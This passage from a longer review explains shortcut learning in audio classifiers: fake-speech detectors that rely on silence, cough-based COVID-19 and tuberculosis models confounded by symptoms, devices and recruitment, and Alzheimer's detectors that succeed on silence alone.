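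Content may therefore be a fair cue in principle, but a detector that has learned the background noise of one dataset is still a horse. Müller and colleagues recommend publishing a trimmed version of ASVspoof 2019 or adding recordings until both classes have similar amounts of silence. Balancing would preserve any useful content, but it would not stop detectors from learning background noise specific to the dataset. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) still finds non-speech to be the main shortcut in standard datasets. It reports that training on trimmed recordings reduced the dependence on non-speech but considerably worsened overall performance.

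## Which cues present-day fake-speech detectors use

The detectors in the silence studies mostly learned from the labelled recordings of a single challenge. Since then, researchers have largely switched to self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and XLS-R. Developers first train these large networks on many hours of unlabelled speech, typically by hiding parts of a recording and making the network predict them. The network turns each 20 milliseconds of sound into a long list of numbers, and a smaller classifier uses those numbers to classify the speech as real or fake. Developers can leave the pretrained network unchanged ("frozen") or keep training it together with the classifier ("fine-tuned").

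These detectors make few errors on the standard datasets, but pretraining does not remove the silence cue. Elabid and Arar used a linear model to predict the length of the silence at the start of a recording from each of WavLM's 12 layers. The model explained about three quarters of the variation in length, whichever layer it used.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest dataset in the series, which contains crowdsourced speech from about 2,000 people in varied surroundings. Earlier editions had studio-quality speech from about 100. The organisers also trimmed the non-speech segments and evened out the sound levels in the evaluation data, but left both unchanged in the training data. A detector trained on ASVspoof 5 can therefore still learn to use silence, but this should not help it much in the official test.

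### Planted cues

One way to test whether a detector will use an irrelevant cue is to plant one. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) did this with ASVspoof 2019 in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*. For example, they converted all the real training recordings to MP3 and back, and left the fake ones alone. They then converted either the real or the fake test recordings in the same way. The MP3 compression indicated the correct class when they had converted the real test recordings, and the wrong class when they had converted the fake ones.

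Five changes to the data were tried, and a separate detector was trained for each arrangement. The table shows the equal error rates (EERs) of an older statistical model, whose EER on the unaltered data was 7.9%.

| Planted change | Same class in training and test | Opposite classes |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.0% | 98–100% |
| White noise | 0.0% | 100% |
| Non-speech replaced by zeros | 0.6–2.4% | 82–91% |
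| Telephone-style encoding (µ-law) | 0.4% | 79–82% |
| Adjusted loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

An EER near 100% means that the detector got almost everything backwards, like the singing detector that had learned loudness. Adjusting the loudness had little effect here, probably because each recording got a random level, which left no consistent difference to learn. Shim and colleagues also tested two neural networks, but the paper lists identical error rates for the two in every row, probably by mistake.

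This experiment shows how readily a detector adopts a cue that separates the classes perfectly, but not which cues detectors learn from the unaltered recordings. The same group has since applied its work on shortcuts to voice biometrics in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (2026).

### A causal definition of a shortcut

A detector may fail on new recordings because it relied on a confound or because the recordings are harder. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Santiago Rubio and colleagues try to separate these explanations by dividing the influences on a recording into three kinds:

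- Intrinsic traces come from speech synthesis itself. An example is the unnatural phase, or alignment of sound waves, produced by a vocoder, the component that generates the final waveform.
- Pipeline traces come from the choices of whoever built a particular system, such as trimming the silence or setting a standard volume.
- Channel effects, such as telephone compression, can alter real and fake speech alike.

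An ideal detector would use only the intrinsic traces. Let Z stand for these, C for a pipeline trace, S for the label and R for the detector's internal representation of a recording. The detector has a shortcut if two conditions hold:

1. C and S are statistically dependent in the training data.
2. R and C are dependent even when Z is fixed.

This is close to Sturm's definition of a horse, which also requires a confound in the data and a model that uses it. A new channel can lower a detector's score even when neither condition holds.

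Rubio and colleagues checked the first condition by measuring eleven properties of the recordings. Non-speech separated the classes strongly in ASVspoof 2019, as earlier studies had found, but barely in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. However, adding the ASVspoof 5 training recordings to the 2019 ones made the classes differ even more in silence.

The second condition is harder to check, because nobody can measure all the intrinsic traces and hold them fixed. The researchers therefore changed parts of a recording that should contain few such traces. Adding silence before the speech, for example, leaves the speech intact. By contrast, removing all sound below 2 kHz made every detector they tested perform much worse, but it may have done so by removing real evidence of synthesis.

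### Four seconds of added silence

For the main test, Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of zeros or white noise to the beginning or end of each recording. All the detectors used XLS-R. Some were trained with a standard method that adds distortion and noise to the training recordings, and others with a broader set of changes that included randomly trimming non-speech.

They measured performance with a detection cost, which combines the two kinds of error at a fixed threshold. Lower is better, and a detector that gives every recording the same answer costs at least 1. The headline result is that leading silence raised one detector's cost by more than 60 times its original value. That original value was only 0.004, however, so even a moderate number of new errors would produce a huge ratio. Converting the published ratios back into costs gives a clearer picture:

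| Training | No silence added | Added to fakes only | Added to all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and noise, 2019 data, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Distortion and noise, 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Distortion and noise, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimming and other changes, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Trimming and other changes, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

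The frozen and fine-tuned detectors in the first two rows reached the same cost when the fakes had added silence. The relative increase was 1.4 for one and 64 for the other because their starting costs were so different.

The length of the added silence is a second possible problem. The detectors take in 64,600 samples, or just over four seconds, and the silence fills 64,000 of them. A detector that keeps only the start of a longer recording would receive less than a twentieth of a second of the original sound. But a detector with no useful sound should have a cost of at least 1 when both classes have added silence, and the detector in the second row stayed at 0.26. Its cost also rose to about 0.18 when the silence came after the fake speech, where the speech would be less likely to be cut off. So the loss of speech probably does not explain the whole result.

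Four seconds is also far more silence than the training recordings contained, so the detectors might have failed because the input was unfamiliar, but the pattern of errors is evidence against this. For the detector in the second row, adding silence to real recordings as well as fakes made almost no difference, so nearly all the new errors must have been fakes that it accepted as real. A detector that had learned to associate silence with real speech would make mostly this kind of error, whereas unfamiliar input would probably also make it label real recordings as fake.

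Rubio and colleagues also compared silence with telephone compression. The common GSM codec raised the costs of the two fine-tuned detectors trained only on 2019 data by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. Rubio and colleagues argue that channel effects tend to hurt all detectors alike, while removing a shortcut hurts only those that depend on it. The comparison is suggestive, but even if narrow training were the only problem, a detector trained on more varied silence would cope better with added silence.

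Two of the paper's conclusions are too strong. It describes the detectors trained with trimming as fully independent of the silence cue, but the cost of one of them doubled when every recording had leading silence and reached about 0.91 when noise was added instead. The paper also says that more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. The extra data did not remove the dependence on silence, but the detector trained on both datasets had a cost of 0.10 on fakes with added silence, compared with 0.26 for the one trained only on 2019 data.

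### Trimming the training data, the test data or both

Adding four seconds of silence makes a recording unusual, a problem that removing silence avoids. Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on each layer of a frozen WavLM network, using ASVspoof 2019 recordings either untrimmed or with the silence at both ends removed. They then tested every classifier on both kinds of recording. *Beyond Silence* (2024) had already tested the same four combinations of training and test recordings on one complete detector. Elabid and Arar tested them on all 12 layers and added a test on the In-the-Wild recordings of public figures.

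Trimming only the test recordings shows how much a classifier depends on silence, while trimming the training recordings too shows how well it can do with other cues. These are the EERs for layer 4 with one method of combining the numbers over time:

| Training recordings | ASVspoof 2019, untrimmed | ASVspoof 2019, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.5% | 7.8% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
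| Trimmed | 5.4% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 15.1% |

Trimming silence from only the ASVspoof test recordings raised the EER of classifiers trained with silence by 6.3 percentage points at layer 4 to 19.9 points at layer 1, with the other layers in between. The EER of classifiers trained on trimmed recordings changed by only 0.1 to 4.1 points, so they made little use of silence even when it was available.

When both the training and test recordings were trimmed, the best layer of WavLM reached an EER of 5.0%, compared with 26% to 27% for Müller and colleagues' detectors. The self-supervised features evidently capture many signs of fakery in the speech itself, although a classifier will rely on silence if its training data allow it.

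Silence also affected which layers seemed best, which matters because researchers often compare layers to find where a network represents signs of fake speech. Layers 1 and 2 ranked sixth and fifth out of 12 with silence but twelfth and tenth without it, so some of their apparent ability to detect fakes came from detecting silence.

#### Differences between attacks

Most of the remaining difficulty comes from a few speech generators. When Elabid and Arar trimmed silence from both training and test recordings, the EER on attack A10 rose by 17 to 24 points, from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%. A10 uses Tacotron 2, the text-to-speech system that Zhang and colleagues also found hard to detect without silence. The EER on A11, which also uses Tacotron 2, rose by 4 to 14 points.

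One voice conversion attack, A17, became slightly easier to detect, with an EER about one point lower. Voice conversion usually preserves silence, so the silence was probably a distraction here. A single average can therefore hide both a serious weakness and a small improvement.

The trimming was also incomplete. It removed only sound at the ends at least 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part, which left some breath and background noise. A classifier that used only the remaining silence still beat chance, with an EER of 33% to 36%. Stricter trimming made the dependence on silence look greater, but it may also have removed quiet speech. At the strictest setting, it removed more than half of the typical real recording.

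#### Results outside the laboratory

On In-the-Wild recordings, trimming had a much smaller effect. When Elabid and Arar trimmed only the test recordings, the EER of classifiers trained with silence changed by at most 1.1 points. Trimming both the training and test recordings usually lowered the EER, for example from 18.3% to 15.1% for layer 4. That estimate is imprecise because the collection has only 54 speakers in each class, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 0.3.

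Even if the improvement is real, the trimmed classifier's error rate was still more than twice as high on In-the-Wild as on ASVspoof. Silence at the ends of recordings cannot explain most of that gap. Unfamiliar generators and recording conditions are a likelier cause. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2025) calls detecting fakes made by a new method one of the field's fundamental problems.

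### Three detectors with different cues

On ASVspoof 5, detectors with similar scores can use quite different cues. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, each fine-tuned together with its own copy of WavLM. Their EERs were 4.1%, 5.3% and 4.0%.

The researchers used integrated gradients to find the moments that mattered most. This method moves in small steps from an average representation of real speech to the representation of the recording being tested. It adds up how much each part of the recording changes the score at each step. Three researchers then listened to 100 recordings and labelled the sounds at the most influential moments.

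AASIST often responded to silence and background sound, and treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA responded to short sounds within words, especially "s" and similar consonants. SLS was most sensitive to word boundaries, missing frequencies and other breaks in the overall sound. Often, all three treated a natural breath as a sign of real speech.

The researchers checked these descriptions by altering the suspected cues throughout the evaluation set. They did not retrain the detectors. The EERs were as follows:

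| Change | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Non-speech made to resemble real silence | 5.1% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Loudest speech sounds smoothed over | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Frequencies from 1,000 to 1,600 Hz weakened | 4.5% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Loud and quiet parts brought closer together | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.3% |

Staněk and colleagues emphasise that, at the original threshold, AASIST accepted 99.99% of fakes after the change to non-speech, up from 4%. SLS accepted 47%, and CA-MHFA only 5.5%. This confirms that silence strongly affects AASIST's scores.

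But AASIST's EER rose by only one point, because the scores of real recordings moved in the same direction as those of fakes. With a new threshold, the detector could still separate them almost as well as before, so it must have had enough other evidence in the speech. The change replaced most of each silent moment with the average silence of real recordings, so it did more than hide a cue. A detector in use has a fixed threshold, so the shift in scores would still be a serious weakness if an attacker could produce it with ordinary audio.

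The results of the speech-sound test fit the descriptions less well. Smoothing over the loudest speech sounds badly hurt the performance of AASIST, which supposedly relied on the background, and had no real effect on CA-MHFA, which supposedly relied on speech sounds. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST treated the smoothing itself as an anomaly, while CA-MHFA switched to other consonants and word boundaries. They may be right, but then the test does not confirm that CA-MHFA depends on the sounds the listeners identified.

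All three detectors also made mistakes on heavily compressed recordings, often labelling real speech as fake. In Rubio and colleagues' terminology, compression is a channel effect, so these errors alone do not show that the detectors learned a shortcut. The shared weakness limits the benefit of combining the detectors. A combination of all three had an EER of 3.8%, only slightly better than SLS alone.

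### Fake voices and fake backgrounds

A recording may contain sounds besides a voice, and those can be synthetic too. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, used mixtures in which the speech and the background sound could each be real or fake. They trained detectors to classify a mixture as fake if either part was fake.

The XLS-R detector had an EER of 9.5% when only the background was fake and 21.2% when only the speech was. Most of the difference came from a single speech generator, SoulX-Podcast, which was absent from the training data. When its speech was the only fake part, the EER was 36.7%, compared with less than 5% for speech from familiar sources. When the background was also fake, the EER for SoulX-Podcast fell to 16.3%, because the detector caught many of these recordings by their fake background while missing the fake voice.

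Filtering the test recordings supported this. Removing frequencies above 7.2 kHz raised the EER for fake backgrounds from 9.5% to 26.2% but hardly affected the EER for fake speech. Removing frequencies below 800 Hz worsened fake-speech detection the most, raising its EER to 32.5%.

A fake background is a relevant cue for the task Ge and colleagues set. It would be irrelevant to determining whether a particular person really said something, because an editor could add synthetic traffic noise to a genuine interview.

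### Repairs

The silence around the speech is trimmed from ASVspoof 5's evaluation data, so a detector cannot score well mainly by measuring it. The three detectors that Staněk and colleagues tested still had equal error rates (EERs) of 4% to 5%, so they must have used other cues. But the recordings still contain background noise and pauses within the speech, and AASIST's scores depended heavily on them.

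Training on trimmed recordings reduces the dependence on silence more directly, but for layer 4 of WavLM it also raised the EER on ordinary ASVspoof 2019 recordings from 1.5% to 5.4%. The 1.5% partly reflected a cue that would be unreliable elsewhere, so the increase is not entirely a loss of useful ability. On ASVspoof 2021, the detector trained on 2019 data with the broader training changes that Rubio and colleagues tried had a cost of 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the one trained with only distortion and noise. However, Rubio and colleagues report that the broader changes made EERs hold up better across datasets.

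Another approach is to specify the permitted cues in advance. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five small classifiers, each for one known flaw of synthetic speech, such as unnatural phase or overly smooth sound. Each classifier learns from trimmed real speech and copies of it with only that flaw added. It outputs a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if its evidence favours "fake" and negative if it favours "real". The final score is the sum of the five ratios.

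This system had an EER of 19.8% on the text-to-speech attacks in ASVspoof 2019, far worse than leading detectors. Adding a sixth classifier that used only the durations of silences lowered the EER to about 12%. On one Tacotron 2 attack, the original five classifiers' scores summed to −0.48 on average, slightly favouring "real". The silence classifier contributed +2.27, which corresponds to odds of almost ten to one in favour of "fake". Because the system keeps that contribution separate, users can see when it determined the result and remove it without retraining the other classifiers.

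## COVID-19 detection from coughs: who was recorded, and how

Researchers who study a disease have to find people who have it, and those people usually differ from the healthy participants in other ways too, such as age, country and type of phone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams reported that software could detect the infection from a cough or a few spoken words. In the largest study of this approach, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.85 on a random split of the data, but only 0.62 when the infected and uninfected people in the test had similar ages, genders and symptoms.

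### The claims of 2020 to 2022

The standard PCR test looks for the virus's genetic material in a swab and needs a laboratory. A test that needed only a phone would have been much faster and cheaper. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) collected coughs from 5,320 people through a website in April and May 2020, hoping to detect even infections without symptoms. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2021) cite the 100% accuracy reported for those infections as an example of the risk of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data.

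By July 2022, at least 93 papers had presented evidence that audio could reveal COVID-19. Of these, 75 reported an AUC or F1 above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90.

Most of these studies used crowdsourced recordings, in which volunteers coughed into their own phones and reported their own test results. This makes it easy to collect thousands of recordings, but researchers don't control who records or under what conditions. Infected people may record in a hospital ward and healthy people at home. After an outbreak in one country, most of the positive recordings may come from speakers of one language. Because infections come in waves, an app update that changes how the audio is recorded can separate the classes. People with symptoms are also more likely to get tested and then join a study.

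Xiong, Berkovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of crowdsourced data and patient-reported outcome measures*, compared coughs from two groups labelled as having COVID-19. One group was 114 people with a positive PCR test, and the other was 114 people who had only reported that they were infected, all from one health network's call centre. A classifier told the groups apart with an average AUC of 0.80. If both groups had the same disease and recorded in the same way, the AUC should have been about 0.5. Some of the self-reported cases may not have been infected, or the groups may have differed in how ill they were or how they recorded.

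The same dataset has a simpler possible cue. Recordings from uninfected people lasted about 3.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for infected people.

### How the choice of participants changed the score

Han and colleagues released an app in April 2020 that collected coughs, breathing and a spoken sentence. They selected 2,478 English speakers with self-reported test results, 514 of them positive, from more than 36,000 participants. They trained a neural network on recordings from positive and negative participants of similar ages and genders, and kept each person's recordings in either the training or the test data. The network's AUC on 200 new people was 0.71 with all three sounds and 0.66 with coughs alone.

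They then deliberately introduced faults that they suspected in earlier studies, and retrained the network each time:

| Data | Overall AUC | AUC within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, split by person | 0.71 | Men 0.71, women 0.73 |
| Balanced, split by recording | 0.80 | People also in the training data 0.90, others 0.70 |
| 85% of negatives are women | 0.75 | Men 0.62, women 0.66 |
| Nearly all Italian speakers are positive | 0.77 | English speakers 0.61, Italian speakers 0.42 |
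| All negatives are over 39 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.74, depending on age |
| All negatives are under 39 | 0.65 | Ages 16 to 39: 0.60 |

Splitting the data by recording improved results only for people whose other recordings were in the training data. The network could recognise their voices and repeat the labels from those recordings, much as genre classifiers could recognise Bob Marley.

In the gender and language rows, the overall AUC is higher than the AUC for either group. This can happen because the overall AUC compares every positive with every negative, including those from different groups. For example, the network can correctly rank an infected Italian speaker above an uninfected English speaker by language alone. It labelled 98% of the recordings from infected Italian speakers as positive, but also all six recordings from the two uninfected Italian speakers. The overall AUC was still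 0.77 with voice alone but 0.64 with coughs alone, presumably because a cough carries less information about a person's language.

The test sets were small, and the 95% interval for the original 0.71 is 0.65 to 0.77, so chance could explain some of the differences in the overall scores. The errors within groups are clearer. When most of the negatives were women, the network detected only 23% of the positive recordings from women, compared with 71% in the balanced data.

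Han and colleagues did not balance symptoms between the two groups, and 84% of the infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of the uninfected people. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and its specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears). Classifying people only by whether they had symptoms would therefore have given an AUC of about (0.84 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.68, close to the network's 0.71.

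### Recruitment in the UK study

*A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (2022) describes a much larger dataset, which the UK Health Security Agency collected so that researchers could evaluate the early claims independently. Between March 2021 and March 2022, volunteers read out a sentence about a cream tea, breathed out sharply three times, and coughed. The labels came from official PCR results. After quality checks, the study included 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

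The volunteers came from the REACT survey and the national Test and Trace service. REACT tested a random sample of people in England, whether or not they felt ill, and most of its volunteers were uninfected. Most people who used Test and Trace got a test because they had symptoms.

The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 in the resulting data. The UK researchers calculated that it would be only 0.15 in a general population where 2% of people are infected. Part of the gap arises because about 35% of the study's participants were infected. At that infection rate, the correlation would be about 0.45 if infected and uninfected participants had symptoms as often as their counterparts in the general population, so the rest of the gap is due to who joined the study.

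### What matching does to a symptom detector

Suppose a study has 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people, and that 90% of the infected people and 10% of the uninfected people have symptoms:

| All participants | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 900 | 100 |
| No symptoms | 100 | 900 |

A program that detects symptoms and labels everyone who has them as infected classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 people correctly. That is 90% accuracy, even though the program cannot tell COVID-19 from a cold.

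Matching means choosing test subjects so that both classes have the same distribution of a suspected confound. Only 100 uninfected people have symptoms, so the researchers keep all of them and a random 100 of the 900 infected people with symptoms. They do the same for people without symptoms:

| Matched participants | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 100 | 100 |
| No symptoms | 100 | 100 |

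The program gives each person the same answer as before, but it is now right about only 200 of the 400, no better than chance. A program that detected some sound specific to the infection, equally well in people with and without symptoms, would keep its score. Matching requires the researchers to discard 80% of their participants.

### The score after matching

The UK researchers grouped people by recruitment source, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and any symptom at all. They then matched infected and uninfected people by keeping equal numbers from each group, which left 907 of each for the test. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (2022) describes the study's statistical design.

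The best model was a neural network pretrained on general audio and speech. It did better with the spoken sentence than with coughs, and these are its AUCs on the sentence:

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random split | 0.846 |
| Standard, unmatched | Matched | 0.619 |
| Matched | Matched | 0.635 |
| Standard, unmatched | Matched, later recordings | 0.621 |
| Matched | Matched, later recordings | 0.604 |

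The first two rows differ in both training and test data, so the drop is between two differently trained systems. The researchers also ran unmatched tests that should have been harder than a random split, one on demographic groups absent from the training data and another on later recordings only. Scores were still inflated, probably because infected volunteers remained much more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones.

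### Comparison with a questionnaire

Early results suggested that the audio might be unnecessary. In *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires*, Shimon, Shafat and colleagues (2021) reported an average accuracy of 80% from coughs and a spoken vowel, and 83% from six questions about symptoms.

The UK researchers made the same comparison on a test set that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. The audio model's AUC was 0.733. A model that used only symptoms and demographic details, such as age, reached 0.757, and adding audio raised this only slightly, to 0.787. By the formula above, a perfect detector of whether someone had any symptoms would have an AUC of 0.725 on this test set.

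The result was similar on Han and colleagues' data, where symptoms and demographic details gave an AUC of 0.81. The UK team's network reached 0.68 from coughs, and Han and colleagues' own reached 0.66.

COVID-19 causes coughing, so symptoms are more relevant to detecting it than inaudible noise is to classifying music by genre. The UK researchers wanted to find a sound caused by the infection that people could not report themselves, which would be more useful than detecting symptoms. A symptom detector might still help where people have a reason to lie about their symptoms, or where a system has to monitor them without asking questions, but in most other settings a questionnaire is simpler.

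### Hearing symptoms and hearing the recording

The inflated scores have two explanations that are easy to confuse. A model may respond to symptoms, which are real sounds from the person but can have many causes, or to the phone, room or file format, which have nothing to do with health. A model that responds to symptoms would keep some value in a new hospital because infected people there would also cough more, but one that responds to the recording setup could easily do no better than chance, or worse.

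Matching in the UK study is the strongest evidence that models used symptoms. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers also matched on age, gender and recruitment source, and did not report how much each contributed. Han's network made errors that also fit this explanation, wrongly labelling as positive 44% of recordings from uninfected people with symptoms but only 15% from uninfected people without them. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025) report in *SympCoughNet* that a network trained on the UK data could infer symptoms from coughs, so symptoms are evidently audible.

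The clearest evidence that models used recording conditions comes from a 2021 competition based on Han and colleagues' data. In *A Summary of the ComParE COVID-19 Challenges*, Coppock, Gerczuk and colleagues (2022) found that every recording with fewer than 12,000 samples per second came from an infected person. There were 30 such recordings in the cough task and 37 in the speech task. These recordings contain no sound above 6,000 Hz, and the missing frequencies are easy to see in a spectrogram.

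The cue came from an ambiguous question in the early version of the app. People who had not taken a test might have chosen "negative", so the organisers discarded all negatives from that period and kept the positives. The early app also allowed low sample rates, which a later version blocked.

Most of the 19 teams' systems labelled all the low-rate test recordings positive. When the organisers removed these recordings from the test, the balanced accuracy of their own cough system fell from 73.8% to 68.6%, and that of their speech system fell from 72.1% to 70.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so chance is 50%. The sample rate thus accounted for about a fifth of the cough system's advantage over chance, and much less of the speech system's.

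Across teams, the competition systems were not clearly better at detecting infection in people with symptoms than in people without them, though the groups were small. The results don't support the idea that the systems were detecting only symptoms.

Matching on symptoms does not remove differences in recording conditions. Researchers can test for those differences by matching on the device, or by checking whether a model can classify the parts of a recording that contain no cough or speech, as others have done with recordings of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients.

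### The signal that remains

The UK study's AUC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.594 to 0.644) is still better than chance, and it was similar across groups with different ages and symptoms. Coppock and colleagues also conclude that the competition recordings contain some signal, but they don't know whether it comes from the infection or from bias in the data.

Perez-Espinosa, Timonet-Andreu and Andreu-Perez (2021), who were developing cough tests, argued for trials in real use in reply to a critique of the field. One company, ResApp, tested its system again on new patients. In the original trial of 741 people, sensitivity was 92%, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *ResApp announces positive results for new novel smartphone-based COVID-19 screening test* (2022). In the second study, sensitivity was 84% and specificity 58%, according to Small Caps' *ResApp Health's takeover bid from Pfizer shaved by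 $53m*. Pfizer, which had offered to buy the company, required a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 71%. The test did better than chance, but it would have wrongly identified 42% of uninfected people as having COVID-19.

The UK researchers suspected that unmeasured confounds explained some of the remaining signal in their data. To check, they replaced the measurements of each infected person's recording with those of the most similar uninfected person. The replacements could not contain sounds caused by COVID-19, so a model that depended on such sounds should have dropped to chance, an AUC of 0.5. The AUC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that confounds produced part of its score. The researchers call their checks inconclusive.

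Symptoms may explain some of the rest. The matching accounted for whether someone had a cough, but not how severe it was. It also did not account separately for fatigue, which about 65% of the infected people in the UK dataset reported, according to Lin and colleagues. A network may be able to detect a severe cough or a tired voice, even among people who gave the same answers to the six items.

### Cough studies in 2025 and 2026

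Recent studies vary widely in whether they keep each patient's recordings in either the training or the test data, match the classes, and test at new sites. In *Cough Audio Recognition for Early Detection of Respiratory Diseases*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2026) reported 83.9% accuracy at separating healthy people from patients with four diseases. They had 2,610 clips from 1,460 people, but do not describe keeping each person's clips on one side of the training/test split. The classes also differed in age, with about a quarter of the healthy clips coming from people under 35, compared with 8% of the lung cancer clips. They did not test the model at a new hospital.

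*CoughSense* (Vincent, 2026) combined four public datasets to recognise five classes, with a balanced accuracy of 82.3%. All the bronchitis and pneumonia recordings came from children under 12 at one hospital in Chengdu, while most of the other recordings came from adults. Vincent suggests that this mismatch made those diseases harder to recognise. It could also have made them much easier, because a system could identify them from the sound of a child's cough or the hospital's microphone.

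CoughSense's data may also contain duplicates like those in GTZAN. Vincent turned each of the 82 pneumonia recordings into eight versions, for example by changing the pitch or adding noise, and reported results for all 656. Versions of the same cough therefore probably appeared in both training and test data. The system recognised 36% of pneumonia recordings without the extra versions and 82% with them. More varied training data and the duplicates may each explain some of this increase.

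SympCoughNet, which takes 14 reported symptoms as input along with the cough, reached an AUC of 0.947 on the UK data. Lin and colleagues kept the original proportions of infected and uninfected people in their test and did not match them on symptoms. The strong link between symptoms and infection among participants therefore raises the score, which is weak evidence of how much the cough adds.

Other researchers are more careful about how they divide patients. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* keeps each person's recordings in a single part of the data. *Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Recording-Level Classification of Respiratory Audio Signals* acknowledges that it could not guarantee this, but it tests on two outside datasets.

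Putting different patients in the training and test sets does not remove a device confound. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) reports that in a standard collection of lung sounds, 122 of the 126 patients were each recorded with only one type of device. One device supplied 63% of the breathing cycles but over 80% of those labelled as containing crackles. A model could learn to associate that device with crackles and apply the association to new patients.

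External test data can have the same problem. *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers* notes that very few tuberculosis studies test on external datasets. But in one of its external tests, all 315 patients come from one dataset and all 315 healthy people from another, so the model could score well by telling the datasets apart rather than by detecting the disease.

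Matching also controls only for the properties that are matched. In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a voice test for chronic lung disease still worked to some degree after the researchers matched patients and healthy people by age. They say they could not rule out that differences in microphones or rooms produced this result.

#### Tuberculosis coughs across countries and phones

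The most thorough recent check is *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026), which tested tuberculosis models across three datasets from Africa and Asia. The researchers kept training and test patients separate and balanced the training data by place and device where possible. Neural networks had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.76 within a dataset and often below 0.6 on another, with exceptions such as a model trained in Zambia that reached 0.74 on one set of coughs from Kenya. A simple model based on clinical facts such as age, HIV status and weight loss was more consistent across datasets. When trained in Zambia, it had an AUC of 0.75 there and about 0.65 on each of the other two datasets.

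In the multi-country dataset, a copy of a leading competition entry seemed to use the country as a cue. When one country's tuberculosis rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the average predicted risk for people *without* the disease was about 12 points higher. With a simpler network, less high-frequency sound and training data balanced by country, the difference was only about 3 points. These changes were tested together, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. The study kept only three countries from this dataset, so the trend may be based on very few data points.

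The Zambian data allowed a cleaner test of devices because the researchers had often recorded the same coughs on several devices at once. Models trained on one device usually did worse on another, even though the patients and clinics were the same. Models trained on a single phone had AUCs of 0.655 to 0.725 on a professional audio recorder that was absent from the training data, and a model trained on all three phones had an AUC of 0.732. Training on multiple phones still helped when Zhang and colleagues kept the number of training recordings the same. Adding phones from different countries could make results worse if the rate of disease differed between phones.

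## Alzheimer's, dysarthria, depression and Parkinson's detected from audio without speech

Clinical speech researchers can check whether a model relies on the microphone or the room by cutting out the speech and training a classifier on what remains. Recordings of two silent people in the same room should be nearly identical, so if the classifier can still tell patients from healthy people, it is probably using the recording conditions. In the most widely used collection of Alzheimer's recordings, a network given only silence was right 98.9% of the time.

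### Silence in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus contains recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing from a standard language test. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to detect the disease from these recordings. They used one recording each from 168 patients and 99 healthy people, so nobody appeared in both the training and test data.

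The corpus comes with timed transcripts, which the researchers used to separate the subject's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silence. They joined all the silent pieces of each recording into one clip and gave the network the first 35 seconds.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mandarin recordings of the same task from a Shanghai hospital. They also used ADReSS and ADReSSo, two sets of Pitt recordings that challenge organisers had already cleaned of noise and adjusted to similar volumes. The last two rows of the table give the results after Liu and colleagues cleaned the Pitt and Mandarin recordings themselves and retrained the network.

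| Recordings | Full recording | Subject's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | Not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | Not tested | 61.3% |
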